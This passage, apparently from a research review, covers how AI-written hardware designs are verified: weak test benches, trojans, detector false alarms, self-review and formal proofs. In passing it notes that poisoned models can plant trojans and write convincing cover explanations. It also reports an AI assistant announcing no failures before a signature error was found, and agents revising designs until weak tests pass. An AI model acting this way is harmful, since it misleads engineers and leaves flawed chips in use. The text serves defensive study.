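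The last row needs more caution. Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues (2025), in *NotSoTiny*, removed one module at a time from small designs that hobbyists and researchers had submitted for manufacture, and asked models to rewrite it. Valid code passed the projects' test benches 95% to 97% of the time, but the best model produced a module equivalent to the original in only 23.4% of its attempts. This result mostly measures how little the test benches check. The median project had one assertion, a statement that checks a result, and its tests exercised about 67% of the code. The models also had to guess the missing module's function from the surrounding code, and an equivalence proof can fail even when two circuits are equivalent.

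A serious error can pass a test that does not check its effect. Iwata and colleagues checked their benchmark by writing a faulty CVA6 module that stored zero whenever a program tried to save a number in memory. The module passed at first because the test compared instructions and registers but not memory.

Errors in a test can also make a working circuit fail. In *VHDLSuite* (2026), a model wrote a circuit and its test bench, and the circuit failed because the model had calculated an expected value incorrectly. Correcting that value fixed the problem. An agent that trusted the test could instead have changed the working circuit to match the wrong value. Tests written by models are often unreliable. *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026) gives overall pass rates of 52%, 70% and 72% for three methods of generating them.

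### A signature unit that passed its tests

Park and colleagues' post-quantum unit had an error of this kind. To sign a message, the unit builds a candidate signature, checks that all its numbers are within certain limits, and starts again if any is too large, so the number of attempts depends on the message. The memory needed two clock cycles to deliver each number, and the checking circuit produced its result before the last one or two numbers arrived.

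For one test message, only the last number in the fifth candidate was outside the limits. The unit accepted that candidate and produced an invalid signature, whereas a correct unit would have continued to the eighth candidate. The unit had passed all its known-answer tests, which compare its outputs with stored correct ones, and about 84,000 further checks. A later run with random inputs from a pool of about 2,200 cases revealed the error.

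The 84,000 checks probably covered far fewer different messages. If one message in 2,200 triggers the error and one in six checks signed a new random message, the run should have found the error about six times. Park and colleagues' claim that more known-answer tests would not have helped seems too strong, because a large enough set of random messages would eventually include one that triggers the error. The number of different messages a test uses matters more than whether the answers were stored in advance.

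After the correction, the unit signed 301,343 messages without a failure. With 95% confidence, fewer than about one in 100,000 such messages would cause an error. This is good evidence against accidental errors that are about this rare, but very weak evidence against trojans. A trigger that waits for one 32-bit pattern in random data would have had only a 0.007% chance of firing during the run.

No standard test material closely resembles the errors that remain after an AI agent has revised a chip design against its tests. Encarsia screens its bugs with one short program, while an agent may revise its design against thousands of tests. The flaws in trust benchmarks are logic that someone added deliberately. The nearest comparison may be Kwiat and Born's trojan, which acts only in the one case that an efficient factory test leaves out. Repeated revision can also leave an error in a case that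 the tests leave out, even without an attacker.

| Origin of the flaw | Closest test material | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistake | Suites of accidental bugs | AI may make other mistakes, or the same ones in other proportions |
| Poisoned model | Trust benchmarks | The attacker's training examples determine the trojan |
| Revision until tests pass | None | The agent's own tests have selected the errors that remain |

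Researchers could build the missing suite from designs that pass a weak test and fail a strong one. According to figures from Ghorab and colleagues, their best model alone produced more than 600 modules that passed a test bench but were not proved equivalent to the reference design. Before including a module, researchers would need to find an input that shows it actually behaves differently from the reference. Meanwhile, a company can hide some of its tests from the agent so that the agent cannot revise the design to pass them.

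### What stands in for a golden model

*VeriInteresting* (2026) points out that formal equivalence checking requires a trusted design for comparison. A new design has none, but existing software can partly take its place. VerCore's agent compared the processor with the simulator Spike, and the AES core's agent used an established Python encryption library. Neither agent wrote its reference, so if it had misunderstood the instruction set or the AES standard, its design would probably have produced different results from the reference.

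A reference written by AI for the project gives less protection. The Python versions that GPT-4 wrote for Tan and colleagues were correct for 94% to 99% of the circuits, depending on the benchmark. If a model misreads a requirement and writes both the reference and the RTL from that misreading, the two agree and the test passes.

Software references also cover only behavior, while many trojan detectors look for logic that has no evident purpose. To judge such logic, an engineer needs to know what the designer intended. Krishna and colleagues had their agent give a network switch a function that starts when a packet contains a particular 32-bit number. Like a trojan trigger, the logic that checks for this number almost never finds a match in random data, and FANCI would probably flag it. But the user's instructions specify the number, so a reviewer can dismiss the alarm.

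The agent worked out most of VerTQ's architecture itself. If a similar comparison appeared in that design, the only explanation might be in a document the agent wrote. A poisoned model could write a convincing explanation for a trojan, so such a document is weak evidence that the logic is harmless.

Unrequested logic can also be useful. According to TechSpot, Frostbite's small processing units take work from busy neighboring units and switch off when there is none, a feature nobody had requested. A reviewer who treated every unrequested function as suspicious would have flagged this feature.

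### False alarms on AI-written RTL

No published study seems to have measured whether trojan detectors raise more false alarms on AI-written RTL than on human-written RTL, but there are reasons to expect that some do. Xiao and colleagues found that learned detectors perform worse on unfamiliar host circuits, and AI-written designs may be unfamiliar in new ways. For example, the agent in *Design Conductor 2.0* wrote two very different AES cores, one for an FPGA and one with 60 pipeline stages for a 7-nanometer process. Dividing the logic into so many stages puts flip-flops close to almost every gate. Hasegawa's detector uses the distance to the nearest flip-flop as a feature, so its results could differ between the two cores even though both perform the same encryption.

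Training data may cause a second problem. The clean designs used in *TrojanLoC* came from public code and teaching material, while GPT-4.1 wrote the infected versions, so a classifier could score well by recognizing GPT-4.1's style instead of malicious logic. It would then wrongly flag clean modules written by AI. The published test could not reveal this because all its clean modules came from the public collection. Detectors that read netlists should be less sensitive to style, since synthesis discards comments and formatting.

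The equivalent modules in *NotSoTiny* would allow a direct test. Each has a human-written original and an AI-written version that does the same thing, so researchers could run a detector on both and compare the alarms. The best model's results would supply about 260 pairs. A study with separate groups of human-written and AI-written designs would need about 550 designs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false alarm rate from 4% to 8%. A study with matched pairs would probably need fewer designs.

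### Language models as reviewers

AI agents already review AI-written hardware. Before implementing VerCore, the agent had a second copy of itself review the plan for the multiplier. The copy worked through seven situations step by step, reported two major concerns and no critical ones, and approved the plan. Later tests against Spike revealed an error elsewhere in the processor, which failed to cancel an instruction after a jump. Krishna and colleagues do not report how many errors the reviews found or missed, so the example shows only that a review like this cannot replace testing.

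Park and colleagues also had several agents challenge one another's conclusions, which in one case corrected a wrong belief about what limited the size of the design. But in ten episodes the assistant, or the developer acting on its output, reached a confident but wrong conclusion. One was an announcement that the unit had no failures, made after the 84,000 checks but before the signature error was found.

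Faruque and colleagues found that language models could spot trojans in RTL, but they did not test whether a model can review its own work. A second copy of the model that wrote a design may share the first copy's misunderstandings, and any poisoning of the model would affect both copies. A different model from another supplier would be more independent. To test it, researchers would have to plant known flaws in some AI-written designs and include clean ones, as in any other detector test.

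### Proofs and the properties they cover

Formal verification does not need a sample of flaws. A proof holds for every input, so it does not matter whether a flaw came from a mistake, a poisoned model or repeated revision. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes systems that use proof results to accept or revise AI-written RTL. It describes trained programs that predict whether two circuits are equivalent as useful only as a filter, because they cannot guarantee that a result holds for every input.

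In the auto-arch-tournament project, an agent proposed changes to a processor and formal verification determined which ones were acceptable. Ten of 73 proposals succeeded and together improved the processor's benchmark score by 92%, according to AI Beat's *When the Agent Designs the Chip*.

A proof covers only the properties that somebody wrote down. For the register that should accept a new value only in a privileged mode and when unlocked, an engineer could write two properties:

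accept → privileged

accept → unlocked

The arrow means "only if". If the design ignores the lock, the first property still holds and only the second fails. An engineer who forgot the second would get a valid proof for a faulty design. Some flaws are also hard to express as a property, as Dessouky and colleagues found with the HACK@DAC bugs.

A correctness proof can rule out some trojans and miss others. A proof that an AES core produces the correct ciphertext for every key, message and sequence of inputs rules out any trojan that alters the ciphertext, however rare its trigger. It does not cover a trojan that leaks the key through the core's power consumption without changing the ciphertext. Some proofs also cover only a limited number of clock cycles. Ghorab and colleagues warn that their equivalence check may miss errors that appear only after more than 30 clock cycles, so it could miss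 a trojan triggered by a slow counter.

AI can also write the properties. According to a summary of *Redwood* (2026), AI produced Redwood's formal proofs along with its RTL and tests. If the AI misreads the specification the same way in all three, the proofs can all succeed on a design that does the wrong thing. Krishna and colleagues call human review the main bottleneck for their agent. Properties are usually much shorter than the RTL they describe, so checking them is probably a better use of a reviewer's limited time than reading all the code.
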